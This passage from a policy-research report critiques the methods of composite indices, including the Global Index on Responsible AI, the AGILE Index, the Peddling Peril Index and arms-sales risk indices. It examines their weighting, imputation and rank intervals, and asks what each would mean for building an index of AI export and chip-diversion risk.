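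A's six scores have a mean of 43 and a variance of 116. To find the share that comes from the formula, the auditor averages A's scores for each formula, which gives 50 and 35. These two averages have a variance of 53, and 53/116 is 46%. The averages for the three sets of weights are 43, 52 and 33, with a variance of 63, so the weights account for the other 54%. In symbols, the share for a choice X is

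V(E[Y | X]) / V(Y)

where Y is the score, E[Y | X] is its average at each setting of X, and V is the variance. This is the correlation ratio that Paruolo and colleagues used to measure the influence of indicators, applied here to the builder's choices.

The shares don't always add up to 100%. If the auditor analyses A's ranks instead of its scores, and counts the tie as second place, the weights account for 70% of the variance, the formula for 20%, and an interaction between the two for the remaining 10%. Switching to the geometric mean moves A down a place under equal or capacity-heavy weights, but doesn't change its rank when half the weight is on control weakness, because A is already last. An auditor who changes one choice at a time and holds the rest fixed will miss such interactions.

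Auditors can't test every possible set of weights, so they usually draw weights at random from a plausible range, often thousands of times. Epoch AI did much the same with the inputs to its smuggling estimates.

A rank interval covers only the choices that the auditor varied. Those choices aren't a random sample of possible indices, so the interval isn't a confidence interval, and a range of 40 to 72 doesn't mean that the true rank has a 95% chance of being in that range. An index built on false data can also have very narrow intervals. An auditor can account for errors in the data by varying the inputs as well as the formula, and for an export index this may matter more than varying the weights. In Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, for example, uncertainty about the detection rate alone can change the estimated volume eightfold.

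### The audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, describe the methodology and audit of an index that scores 135 countries on how they govern AI, from a human rights perspective. The index has three main components, which its builders call pillars:

- **AI policy (weight 0.6).** Researchers in each country looked for laws, policies and government programmes on 17 topics, such as children's rights and public procurement. Each topic is worth up to 22 points, 16 for laws and policies and 6 for programmes.
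- **Civil society engagement (0.1).** This covers the work of campaigners, unions and research groups, and whether governments consult them.
- **Enabling conditions (0.3).** These are 15 indicators from other organisations, including the World Bank's rating of the rule of law and two of V-Dem's measures.

The weights date from the first edition, when the core team set them by budget allocation. Civil society gets only a tenth of the weight, partly because its data are less comparable between countries, although the OECD handbook warns about weighting by data quality.

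The auditors used an adapted version of a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They combined seven ways of normalising the indicators, three sets of weights (published, equal and random) and two formulas (the ordinary average and the geometric mean) to produce 42 rankings. Five more rankings use only the order of the countries on each indicator or component. The total of 47 implies only one random set of weights for each combination of normalisation method and formula, although an auditor could draw thousands.

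Adeleke and colleagues describe the audit as independent. In the index's main report, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) thank Daniela Benavente, who also co-authored the methodology, for a statistical review. If that review was the audit, the auditor was not fully separate from the people who built the index.

The published intervals use only the models that normalise the indicators linearly and then take an ordinary average. Under these models, 32.6% of countries move five places or fewer, and 65.2% move ten or fewer. The other 47 countries move more than ten places.

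| Country | Published rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7 to 19 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26 to 49 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31 to 62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102 to 131 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 to 135 |

Ranks are most stable at the top and bottom. About half of the countries ranked between 46th and 90th can move more than ten places, compared with fewer than a third of those above them and fewer than a quarter of those below. Adeleke and colleagues note that this pattern is common in composite indices. It would be a serious weakness in an export index, because few people need an index to identify the most and least risky countries, and the hard licensing decisions concern the countries in between. If a government treated the top 50 countries in this index differently from the rest, its decisions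 on 11 countries would depend on the builders' choices, because those countries' rank intervals cross the cutoff.

Many intervals are lopsided. South Africa could rise 29 places but fall only two, while China could rise only two but fall 30. This is because AI policy, the component with the most weight, is South Africa's lowest score and China's highest. In the main report, South Africa scores 10.8 for AI policy, 43.7 for civil society and 62.7 for enabling conditions, while China scores 50.9, 33.3 and 48.5. With the published weights, China's final score is 43.6 and South Africa's is 29.7. With equal weights, and the same penalty for China's misuse of AI, they would score 39.8 and 39.1. The 35-place gap between them therefore comes almost entirely from giving AI policy six times the weight of civil society and twice the weight of enabling conditions.

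Two countries' rank intervals can overlap even when their order is not in doubt. The United Kingdom's interval is 6 to 11 and Greece's is 10 to 19, but the United Kingdom scores higher on all three components and both countries lose the same percentage for misuse, so no set of positive weights would put Greece ahead. A builder could make such comparisons easier by publishing, for each pair of countries, the share of models in which one outranks the other.

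### The models left out of the published intervals

Of the 47 rankings, 15 come from linear models with an ordinary average. For each country, the auditors dropped the highest and lowest of these 15 ranks, so each published interval covers the remaining 13. This trimming is reasonable if a single outlying model would otherwise set one end of the interval, but 15 is a small number to trim from, and five of the 15 models use equal weights.

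The larger omission is the geometric mean. Adeleke and colleagues report that it moved ranks more than any other choice, especially when combined with equal weights. They leave it out partly because the survey data contain many zeros. AI policy is new, so many countries have nothing on a given topic, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. They also argue that restricting the intervals to linear models makes them easier to interpret and keeps them "consistent with the methodological assumptions adopted by GIRAI" (the index's abbreviation).

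Multiplying component scores gives a total of 0 to any country with a 0 in one component. Kosovo, which scores 0 for AI policy and 60.9 for enabling conditions, would get the same total as South Sudan, which scores 0 and 12.8. The auditors had already dealt with this by adding 50 to every component score before multiplying and subtracting 50 afterwards. This adjustment also made the test they left out a mild one. It lowers South Africa's score from 29.7 with the ordinary average to 26.4, while a plain geometric mean would lower it to 21.1.

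The argument from consistency is weak because an audit is meant to test the builder's assumptions. One of the most disputable assumptions in the index is that good enabling conditions can make up for having no AI policy, and the published intervals depend on it. Uneven scores like South Africa's are also a fact about the country, not a statistical accident. It makes more sense to exclude the five rankings that use only the order of countries, since they ignore the size of the differences. Adeleke and colleagues could have published two intervals for each country, one for the linear models and one that includes the geometric mean. Readers who see only "40 to 72" could easily assume that it covers everything the auditors tried.

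In the sensitivity analysis, Adeleke and colleagues order the choices by influence, from linear normalisation at the bottom, through weights and then rank-based methods, to the geometric mean near the top. They don't report the percentage of variance due to each choice, so a reader can't tell whether the weights account for 20% of it or 60%.

They also removed one indicator at a time. Removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources changed the ranking most, shifting countries by a combined 34 places, or about a quarter of a place each. The shift is small mostly because the index has many indicators, and this one carries only 3% of the total weight. Builders sometimes present such a result as proof of robustness, but it provides little information about the weights of the three components.

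Adeleke and colleagues conclude that the audit shows the index is reliable. That seems fair for countries at the top and bottom of the table and for broad groups of countries, but too generous for exact ranks in the middle.

### The penalty for unacceptable-risk systems

After combining the three components, the builders reduce the score of any country whose government has used AI in ways they consider an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy. The categories include mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, AI-driven cyberattacks and influence operations, and AI weapons. A country's score falls by 4% if it has documented cases in one category, 7% for two, 9% for three, and 10% for four or more. The penalty affects 35 of the 135 countries.

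The published scores imply that the Netherlands and China lost the full 10%, Israel 9%, the United States 7% and Myanmar 4%. Egypt and Turkmenistan lost nothing. Without penalties, the Netherlands would rank first with 77.2 points, ahead of France and Norway, instead of fifth with 69.5.

Detection bias probably explains why the Dutch government appears to misuse AI in more ways than Myanmar's military government does. The Netherlands has courts, journalists and auditors who find and publish such cases. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that transparent countries may suffer from this bias and that closed ones may have unreported cases. They argue that the diversity of the 35 countries shows that collecting the evidence is feasible. But finding some cases in many kinds of country does not show that researchers find the same share of cases in each.

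The formula adds further problems. Researchers record at most one case per category, so a trial of facial recognition at one railway station could count as much as a national network. A fifth category does not reduce the score further. Because the reduction is a percentage, countries with high scores lose the most points. The Netherlands, for example, loses 7.7 points, while Myanmar loses 0.5. Adams and colleagues accept that a government responsible for serious violations may still score fairly well.

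None of the 47 rankings varies the penalty, so the published intervals don't reflect any uncertainty about it. The interval for the Netherlands is 5 to 13, which excludes first place, where the country would rank if its cases had not come to light. An export index that deducted points for documented transfers would have the same flaw. Its builder could at least include "no penalty" among the alternatives in the audit.

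### Missing and withheld data

On average, the 15 borrowed indicators each cover 96.4% of the countries. The gaps are concentrated in a few places, with eight missing values for Palestine, seven for Kosovo and five each for Antigua and Barbuda and for Hong Kong. If a source had an older figure for the country, Adeleke and colleagues used it. Otherwise they generally imputed the value, estimating it as the average for countries in the same region and World Bank income group. When several peer groups looked suitable, they checked which one gave a plausible value, which leaves some room for judgement.

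To test this, the auditors replaced the estimates with zeros. Most countries' ranks hardly changed, but Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine moved by ten or more places, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine by at least four. Adeleke and colleagues concede that the first two countries' ranks may reflect the imputation method instead of actual policy. Antigua and Barbuda's rank is especially sensitive to imputation because enabling conditions make up 96% of its score, and a third of those indicators are estimates. Its published interval, 103 to 114, does not account for this uncertainty.

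Filling a gap with zero is an extreme test because it assumes that the country is the worst in the world. A fairer test would fill each gap with the score of a randomly chosen peer, and repeat this many times. If three peers score 40, 60 and 80, using their average would always give 60, while random draws would make the rank interval reflect the differences between them.

The AGILE Index, produced by a group of research institutes in Beijing, handles missing data differently. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, multiply the previous year's figure by the average growth rate across all countries. If there is no earlier figure, they use the same country's other scores to estimate the value. Adeleke and colleagues think estimates from peers are usually better, and for export risk they are surely right. If country A's score for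 control weakness were missing, averaging its other two scores would give 70, when the true figure is 10.

All these methods assume that values are missing at random, meaning that among countries in the same region with the same income, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. The assumption is plausible for Antigua and Barbuda, because international databases often skip very small states. It fails when a government hides a figure because the figure is bad. Suppose six similar states have control weaknesses of 20, 30, 40, 50, 80 and 90, and the two worst refuse to publish. Imputation gives both of them the average of the other four, 35, which makes them look safer than two of the states that reported honestly.

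More data from honest states would not solve the problem of missing figures, because the reason a figure is missing is itself evidence about the state. An index builder could assume that a state that hides a figure is at least as bad as its peers, let the missing value range from the peers' average up to 100, and publish the wide rank interval that results. Applying this to every gap would be unfair to poor or tiny states that lack statisticians. The other figures a state publishes can help distinguish the two cases. A customs service that reports detailed figures for clothing and furniture but none for servers is probably withholding the server figures deliberately.

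Some missing data never appear as gaps. In the survey for the Global Index on Responsible AI, a country scores zero on a topic if researchers find no policy or government programme, even if one exists. The 96.4% coverage does not apply to this part of the index. Secrecy therefore lowers a country's policy score, but it raises the final score if it hides misuse. Most records of harmful exports resemble the records of misuse, so secrecy would usually make a country look better in an export index.

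An index can also omit entire countries, and Russia, Iran and North Korea are not among the 135. The builders chose countries where they could recruit suitable researchers or already had partner institutions. They also left out Sweden and Denmark, so the gaps aren't limited to closed states. But researchers are generally hardest to recruit in closed states, some of which may be among the most important sources of AI-enabled weapons and surveillance tools. Rank intervals don't measure the effect of leaving these countries out.

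### Other AI indices

The AGILE Index ranks 40 countries on 43 indicators in four equally weighted components: the level of AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments such as laws, and governance effectiveness. China comes first and the United States second. Neither the ranking nor the methodology includes rank intervals, and the index sorts countries into three tiers with cut-offs at 50 and 60 points.

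China overtook the United States for first place in 2025. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the American government's repeal of an executive order on AI safety, which lowered its score for legislation. But they give 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force and 50 for one in preparation, and their scoring rules list the United States as an example of a country with 100. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation. Chinese public bodies funded the research, which doesn't prove bias but gives outsiders a reason to want an audit. If China stayed first under most reasonable weights and formulas, critics would have weaker grounds for objecting to the ranking.

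The index also counts recorded AI incidents against a country. Zeng and colleagues find that poorer countries score slightly higher than rich ones on the governance environment, and they attribute this to lower exposure to AI risk. Detection bias could explain some of the difference instead, if incidents in poorer countries are less likely to be recorded.

The same Beijing research group also produced the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which scores 40 countries on six components, including national safety institutes, safety research and participation in international agreements. It ranks the United States first with 76.0, the United Kingdom second with 74.6 and China third with 72.7. This ranking and the one that China leads came out five months apart. Both could be right because they measure different things, but which country governs AI best depends on how "best" is defined.

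The safety index doesn't publish intervals either. They are needed for its middle ranks, where the ten countries from Argentina in 13th place to Malaysia in 22nd are within 2.1 points of each other. One component, preparation for existential risks from AI, hardly separates countries because 60% of it is based on government strategy, and the researchers found that no government had one. The other 40% is based on a rating of six companies, which come from only three of the 40 countries.

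Yi Zeng and Enmeng Lu, who worked on the AGILE Index, also helped write the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which came out in November. Unlike that index, the report doesn't rank countries. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators and puts each country in one of five tiers, from S (the best) to D, on each indicator. The report doesn't add up the results, and it warns against reading them as a judgement of any country's ability to govern AI.

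The tiers follow rules instead of weights. To reach tier A for reporting AI incidents, for example, a country must have an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of authorities handling an incident. A country without such a record can't reach tier A, however many laws it has. About a quarter of the 24 countries reach tier A or S on this indicator, compared with about two thirds for setting technical standards.

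Assigning tiers by rule avoids the trade-offs hidden in an average, and anyone who disputes a tier can point to the specific fact that decided it. But choosing the rules still involves judgment. For cross-border sharing of risk information, a country with agreements and joint warnings stays in tier B until it takes part in a multinational exercise, and another team might not have required an exercise. An auditor could test how much such choices matter by dropping one condition at a time and counting how many countries change tier. The World Internet Conference also notes that a "no" means only that researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so closed states face the same problem with undocumented policies as in the other indices.

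| Source | Countries | What it scores | Overall ranks | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 135 | AI policy, civil society, enabling conditions | Yes | Yes, from linear models only |
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | AI development and governance | Yes | No |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 | Institutions, laws, research and cooperation on AI safety | Yes | No |
| World Internet Conference | 24 | Readiness to govern advanced AI | No | Not applicable |

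Several other indices measure how well countries can develop or use AI. Adeleke and colleagues describe the latest (2025) edition of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index as a measure of how ready governments are to use AI in the public sector. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and Tortoise Media's Global AI Index covers implementation, innovation and investment. The OECD tracks how countries carry out its recommendation on AI, and the Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index compares national policies with democratic standards.

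### Domestic governance and export risk

None of these indices is designed to score harmful exports. The Global Index on Responsible AI measures how a government treats people at home. Its closest link to arms or surveillance sales is a 10% deduction from the score of any law or policy that exempts defence and security. The World Internet Conference's index excludes military AI, and none of its 22 indicators measures whether a country controls what its companies sell abroad.

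A country's domestic AI governance is a poor guide to its export risk. Italy ranks second of 135 in the Global Index on Responsible AI, yet it is one of the three countries where Graham and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the spyware trade. The five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security singles out for the risk of chip diversion are all in the top half of the index: Brazil is 11th, Singapore 40th, Indonesia 53rd, Malaysia 54th and Thailand 60th. A law on algorithmic transparency, for example, doesn't stop anyone from exporting servers. Countries with busy ports and large data centres may also be more likely to have an AI policy.

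Some indicators would have to change sign in a leakage index. More AI infrastructure improves a country's score in the AGILE Index, but it would raise the country's risk in a leakage index because it adds to supply capacity. A builder who used the overall AGILE score as a measure of safety would therefore be counting infrastructure that smugglers want as a sign of lower risk.

Individual indicators are more useful than the overall scores. According to Zeng and colleagues, Tortoise has added semiconductor manufacturing to its index, which could help estimate supply capacity. The World Internet Conference records whether a country has carried out joint AI investigations with foreign authorities since 2024, which is weak but relevant evidence on enforcement. The World Bank's rule of law rating might also give some indication of how easily smugglers can bribe officials. The builder would need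 the original data for each indicator, because the published totals mix these indicators with dozens unrelated to exports.

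## How arms and export-control indices were built and what they missed

An index of harmful AI exports has more in common with indices of export controls and arms sales than with rankings of domestic AI governance. Some of these indices grade a country's trade controls, some grade the buyers of weapons, and one combines the size of a country's arms sales with the risk of its customers. The first approach proved incomplete after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when restricted goods reached Russia through countries whose controls were, on average, better than the world average.

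### Grading export controls

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit that works on nuclear proliferation, built the Peddling Peril Index to find the weak links in the world's trade controls. Law enforcement officials, congressional staff and outside experts could not agree on where these were at a workshop it hosted in 2015. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks 200 countries and territories by how well they control trade in sensitive goods. It focuses on goods for nuclear weapons but also covers missiles, other weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms.

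The index has 104 indicators. Of these, 88 add points, nine deduct them and five give extra credit. The last two are rounds of expert judgement, which can raise or lower a score. Project staff weighted each indicator by its relevance to effective controls and grouped the indicators into five areas, with a maximum of 1,300 points:

| Area | What it covers | Maximum points | Average share achieved |
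|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment | Membership of treaties and control groups | 100 | 58% |
| Legislation | Laws on exports, imports and transit | 200 | 63% |
| Monitoring | Ability to detect sensitive trade | 200 | 54% |
| Proliferation finance | Ability to stop payments for illicit trade | 400 | 30% |
| Enforcement | Action against traffickers | 400 | 42% |

Countries score highest on legislation and lowest in the two areas worth the most points, so a government can't raise its score much by passing laws and ignoring them. But the index adds the five areas together, so a perfect score on finance makes up for having neither export laws nor any means of monitoring trade. Only 76 countries have export laws that Albright and colleagues consider comprehensive enough, covering both nuclear and dual-use goods.

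The researchers began with about 150 possible indicators, but the first edition, in 2017, kept only 97 because data were missing for many of the others. The measures they had to drop included how well a government knows the supply chains in its country and whether its intelligence services can detect smuggling networks. Both are probably better guides to smuggling than treaty membership. Much of the data comes from a UN committee's tables of national laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and from evaluations by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering. Both sources contain a lot of self-reporting. Staff checked the laws against the original texts where they could, and interviewed experts with direct knowledge of more than 60 countries.

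Some indicators deduct points, so scores range from −188 to 1,083. A negative enforcement score reflects a state's refusal to enforce international sanctions and its willingness to let illicit goods through. The total therefore combines known misconduct with laws and treaties, and the low scores of notorious offenders partly reflect their existing reputation. The scale also has no true zero, so an index builder can't simply multiply the scores by supply capacity.

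Small differences between scores mean little. The countries ranked 7th to 13th are within six points of each other, and the list of the top 50 gives no uncertainty intervals. The researchers use a statistical method to sort all 200 countries into four clusters, but the gaps between some clusters are small. Seven points separate the second cluster from the third (586 and 579), and eight separate the third from the fourth (329 and 321). An indicator that adds points is worth about 15 on average, so one disputed answer could move a country across either boundary.

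Clusters can also exaggerate progress. Between the 2021 and 2023 editions, every cluster's average score rose by 45 to 89 points, but the average across all countries rose by only 33. This happened because the boundaries between clusters moved up. The weakest members of each upper cluster dropped into the one below, which raised the average of the cluster they left and often that of the cluster they joined.

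### Tiers by potential

Albright and colleagues also divide countries into three tiers, so that small islands aren't compared with major industrial economies. Tier One has 56 countries that can supply a significant part of what a state needs to build weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them. Tier Two has 58 countries that smugglers might use for transshipment (routing goods through a third country). The other 86 countries are in Tier Three.

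A high score requires two thirds of the points in Tier One and half in the other two tiers, and 67 countries meet that standard. Kazakhstan misses the Tier One cutoff with 842 points, although Kyrgyzstan meets the Tier Two cutoff with fewer. The team debated these cutoffs intensely and warns that meeting them does not mean a country's controls are adequate.

Tiers are a sensible way to compare similar countries, but they don't affect the scores. A country with no sensitive goods to smuggle and one with a large nuclear industry get the same total if their controls are equally good. Each country is also placed in only one tier, based on its main characteristic, although many countries both make sensitive goods and pass them on. An AI index that assigned each country to a single tier would lose information. Malaysia, for example, hosts large data centres and is also a transit route for chips,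 so it needs separate scores for supply capacity and exposure.

### Russian procurement after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the institute could compare its scores with a real smuggling effort. In *A Strategic Challenge*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) identified 31 countries that had supplied Russia or served as transit points, and looked up their scores in the 2021/2022 edition. The group averages below come from the published country scores.

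| Group | Countries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common transshipment points named by the United States | 17 | 725 |
| Other transshipment points identified by the institute | 3 | 979 |
| Makers of dual-use goods found in Russian military programmes | 7 | 984 |
| Suppliers of munitions and military equipment | 4 | 105 |
| All countries in the index | 200 | 546 |

The 17 transshipment points as a group scored above the world average in all five areas, including enforcement. They include Singapore, with 963 points, and the United Arab Emirates, with 847. Of the 17, only Uzbekistan (519) and Nicaragua (403) scored below the world average overall.

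The index did better with the four countries that sent weapons. North Korea scored −172, Iran −8.5 and Syria 75, though Belarus scored 526, close to the world average. These exports were deliberate, and good controls do not prevent a sale that the government wants. The three low scores reflect those countries' disregard for international controls in general. Other deliberate exporters may be less open about it, so the index could miss them.

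The quality of a country's controls isn't enough to measure leakage, which also depends on how many people try to smuggle goods through. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of points a country fails to earn equals the share of smuggling attempts that succeed there. Then 26% of attempts would succeed in Singapore and 69% in Nicaragua. Singapore would still leak more if it faced more than 2.7 times as many attempts, which is plausible for one of the world's busiest ports.

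Good general controls may also fail to cover the goods that smugglers want. Many products that Russia needed were not on national control lists, so exporters needed a licence only if they knew about a forbidden use or user, which Russian buyers hid. Until the war, most governments treated Russia as a normal trading partner and a respectable member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls among its member states. The index mainly measured readiness for a different threat. An AI index could repeat this mistake by giving a country credit for strict nuclear licensing when it has no rules on AI servers.

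Kyrgyzstan shows how a good score can hide a specific gap. It earned 687 points, but it belongs to a customs union with Russia that minimises checks on goods crossing between them, so a diverter who gets a shipment into Kyrgyzstan can easily move it on to Russia. Customs unions and free-trade zones may therefore deserve their own indicator under exposure in an AI index.

Albright and colleagues point to weak enforcement as a partial explanation. Seven of the 17 transshipment points, including China, India and Turkey, earned less than half of the enforcement points despite fairly good laws. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores below half are normal, and the world average for enforcement was still only 42% in the next edition. The other ten countries on the American list also became common routes to Russia, even though they earned at least half of the points.

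The tiers performed better than the scores. None of the 31 countries was in Tier Three, although a random draw would have included about 13, based on the tier sizes in the 2023/2024 edition. The team had also assigned the tiers before the invasion, so it couldn't have fitted them to the result. But the finding depends partly on the researchers' decision to exclude five countries because they didn't know whether the goods were restricted or had reached the Russian military. One of the five, Bahrain, is in Tier Three in the later edition. Tiers One and Two also hold 114 countries in total, so the tiers are more useful for ruling countries out than for choosing which ones to investigate.

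This sample can't show whether better controls reduce leakage. The researchers chose countries because they had already helped supply Russia, and had no comparison group of similar countries that goods did not pass through. The American list also records routes that American officials noticed, and the institute chose the other 14 countries itself.

Raw scores can be misleading, as a rough comparison within Tier Two shows. In the 2021/2022 edition, 15 Tier Two countries earned more than half of the available points, and five of them are on the American list: Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan. Of the 40 or so Tier Two countries with lower scores, only Uzbekistan and Nicaragua are on it. Countries with more trade, or more trade with Russia, may have both better controls and more goods to divert. That explanation is more likely than better controls attracting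 smugglers. If two ports handled the same trade for the same buyers, the one with better controls should still have less diversion, and the Russian comparison doesn't contradict that.

The same pattern appears in AI chips. Of the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security singles out for diversion risk, Singapore ranks 5th in the index's 2023/2024 edition, Malaysia 40th and Brazil 50th, and Thailand earned more than half of the points. Only Indonesia missed both the top 50 and the list of high scorers. The index also does not identify deliberate exporters of spyware. Italy ranks 24th and Israel 39th. These rankings are a good reason not to reuse the index's total score for AI exports, though they are no criticism of an index about weapons proliferation.

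### Scoring the buyers

An exporter with perfect controls can still choose dangerous customers. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank in Washington, publishes an Arms Sales Risk Index that scores countries as potential buyers of American weapons. It averages six existing indices, which cover four sources of risk:

| Source of risk | Index | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index | 1/6 |
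| Instability | The Fund for Peace's Fragile States Index | 1/6 |
| Treatment of citizens | Freedom House's Freedom in the World | 1/6 |
| Treatment of citizens | Expression and information score of the Human Freedom Index | 1/6 |
| Conflict | Global Terrorism Index | 1/6 |
| Conflict | Uppsala and Oslo researchers' Armed Conflict Dataset | 1/6 |

The researchers use min-max scaling to put each of the six indices on a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 100 (highest), then average them with equal weights, saying that they have no theoretical or empirical reason to do otherwise. But two of the four sources of risk have two indices each, so conflict and treatment of citizens each get a third of the weight, while corruption and instability each get a sixth.

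The weighting matters for countries with uneven scores. A peaceful, free country that is as corrupt and unstable as possible would score 100 on two indices and 1 on the other four, for an average of 34. If the four sources of risk had equal weight, it would score 50.5. The Cato Institute connects corruption and instability with the theft or resale of weapons, and repression and conflict largely with their misuse. Corruption and instability are therefore probably the most relevant risks when a buyer of AI chips might pass the chips on, but they have the least weight.

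The six indices also overlap. Freedom House and the Human Freedom Index both cover freedom of expression, and human rights is one of the 12 indicators in the Fragile States Index. The researchers acknowledge that some of their sources are correlated but argue that each adds something different. Each may, but their influence still isn't equal. The scores for conflict and state violence, which the researchers discuss when explaining a change of data, had correlations of 0.83 and 0.91 with the overall index. The squares of these correlations are 69% and 83%, far more than the one sixth (17%) that each score nominally contributes.

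One of the six indices uses a conflict dataset with only three levels (no conflict, low and high), so a change of level can move a country's overall score sharply. When the Cato Institute began collecting data, Kuwait was supporting Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen and scored 100 for conflict. It stopped soon afterwards and its conflict score fell to 1. That drop alone lowers the average of the six indices by 16.5 points. By comparison, India's overall score rose by only six points over five years, although its human rights score worsened by 14.

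Kuwait's withdrawal did reduce the risk that its weapons would be used in Yemen, but the index gave even a supporting role the maximum score, leaving no intermediate score between full participation and peace. When the researchers recalculated the trend without the conflict data, they found that the countries receiving the most American weapons had become riskier. An index of AI exports would have the same scoring problem if it used yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a buyer is at war or under an arms embargo. Its builder could instead score involvement in several steps or average it over a few years.

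Borrowed indices can also change without warning. When the publisher of the Global Terrorism Index switched to a source that tends to record fewer attacks, many countries' risk scores dropped sharply, although terrorism had not necessarily declined. The Cato Institute rescaled the new figures to match the average of the previous four years, which restores continuity but could hide part of a real decline. Cato also replaced the US State Department's human rights reports as a source because their scores moved in large steps. A builder who relies on six other organisations needs to keep old copies of their data and publish the effect of each change.

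To turn a score for buyers into a score for sellers, the researchers calculate the average customer risk:

average customer risk = sum of (buyer's risk × value of sales to that buyer) / total value of sales

One index of arms-sales risk has been used to compare American presidents by their buyers' average risk score. The average was 45 under Barack Obama, 41.1 under Donald Trump in his first term, 40.7 under George W. Bush and 38.4 under Joe Biden. All four figures use the buyers' scores from 2021. Using a single year's scores separates changes in who buys from changes in how buyers behave, but it also means that old sales are judged by later events. Afghanistan's score for 2021, the year the Taliban took power, is applied to weapons that Obama's administration delivered years earlier. An AI index meant to judge licensing decisions should use the buyer's score on the date of the licence.

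A seller can also lower its average by adding safe sales, which do nothing to reduce harm. If a country sells $1 billion of surveillance equipment to a buyer with a risk score of 90, its average customer risk is 90. If it then sells another $9 billion to a buyer with a score of 20, the average falls to 27, although the first buyer still has the same equipment. The average describes a seller's mix of customers well, but it can't measure total harm. The researchers advise treating an extreme score on any single source of risk as a warning, and an average would conceal such a score.

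### Combining volume with customer risk

The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, scores arms exporters on how much they sell and to whom. Its Commitment to Development Index ranks large economies on policies that affect poorer countries, and includes arms exports in its security component. The center's *Undermining Global Security* (2021) explains the results of the 2020 edition, which covered 40 countries.

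The first measure is the value of arms exports as a share of gross national income. It gives equal weight to the latest year and to the average of up to four earlier years, because a few large deliveries can distort a single year. Israel exported arms worth 1.9% of its income, Russia 0.92% and South Korea 0.37%. The United States exported the most in dollars ($30.9 billion), but it has a far larger economy. Dividing by income suits an index of how responsibly governments behave relative to their means, but not an index of total harm.

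The second measure is customer risk. Robinson, Cichocka and colleagues (2020), in *The Commitment to Development Index*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Take three figures for each of 160 importing countries: a World Bank rating of how much voice citizens have, military spending as a share of GDP, and income per head.
2. Convert them to z-scores, so that less voice, more military spending and lower income all raise the score, and average the three.
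3. Rank the importers and spread the ranks evenly from 1 (least prone to conflict) to 10 (most prone).
4. Average these weights across the exporter's sales, in proportion to their value.

If r is an importer's place counting up from the least conflict-prone, its weight is therefore

weight = 1 + 9 × (r − 1) / 159

Some of the resulting scores are odd. Qatar and Oman are both Gulf monarchies, but Qatar scores 1.3, the same as Austria and slightly lower than Sweden, while Oman scores 9.8, close to Syria and Yemen. The conversion from rank to score is correct. Qatar is seventh from the safe end, which gives 1 + 9 × 6/159 = 1.3, and Oman is 157th, which gives 1 + 9 × 156/159 = 9.8. The difference must come from the three figures used to calculate the ranks.

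The Center for Global Development doesn't list those figures alongside the ranking, but the formula suggests an explanation. Z-scores have no upper or lower limit, so one extreme value can outweigh the other two. Consider two invented autocracies, one very rich and the other heavily armed:

| | Rich autocracy | Heavily armed autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of voice | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Military spending | 0 | 4 |
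| Low income | −4.5 | −0.6 |
| Average | −1.1 | 1.5 |
| Average with z-scores capped at ±2 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

Qatar and Oman would probably end up near opposite ends of the ranking, even though citizens have equally little voice in both. Qatar's low score is most likely due to its very high income, but a missing figure for military spending could also lower it if the researchers ignored the gap or filled it with a low value. Recomputing both scores with capped z-scores, and then without military spending, would show which explanation is right.

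For an exporter, a $1 billion sale to Oman adds 7.5 times as much weighted risk as the same sale to Qatar. Low income may be a reasonable predictor of civil war, the risk Robinson and colleagues want to capture. It makes much less sense as a predictor of harm from spyware or facial recognition, because a rich autocracy can buy more of these tools and hire more people to use them. An AI index that copied this formula would rate some of the most capable buyers of surveillance technology as safe as Austria.

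The 2020 edition scored volume and customer risk as separate indicators. A country with tiny sales to dangerous buyers could therefore do badly on one of them despite causing little harm. Wickstead and Mitchell (2025), in *The Commitment to Development Index*, multiply the two measures instead. If all the figures come from the same year, the total value of sales cancels out:

(total sales / national income) × (risk-weighted sales / total sales) = risk-weighted sales / national income

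This fixes the main problem with average customer risk. A seller can no longer dilute a dangerous sale by adding safe ones, because any extra sale makes the score worse. The weights run from 1 for the safest buyers to 10 for the riskiest, so $10 billion of weapons for Luxembourg counts as much as $1 billion for Libya. If sales to the safest buyers do no harm, the scale should start at zero. The starting point is partly a political choice, and it would matter a lot for AI chips, most of which probably go to buyers that no regulator worries about.

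In the new edition, Wickstead and Mitchell also manually kept Ukraine's military spending at its 2022 level, because the 2023 figure was so high that it would have distorted every importer's z-scores and penalised countries for arming Ukraine against the invasion. Few readers will object to this correction. But the formula doesn't distinguish an aggressor from a country defending itself, so someone has to decide which exceptions to make. An index is easier to defend if its makers set the rules for such exceptions before a crisis occurs.

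### Countries that don't report

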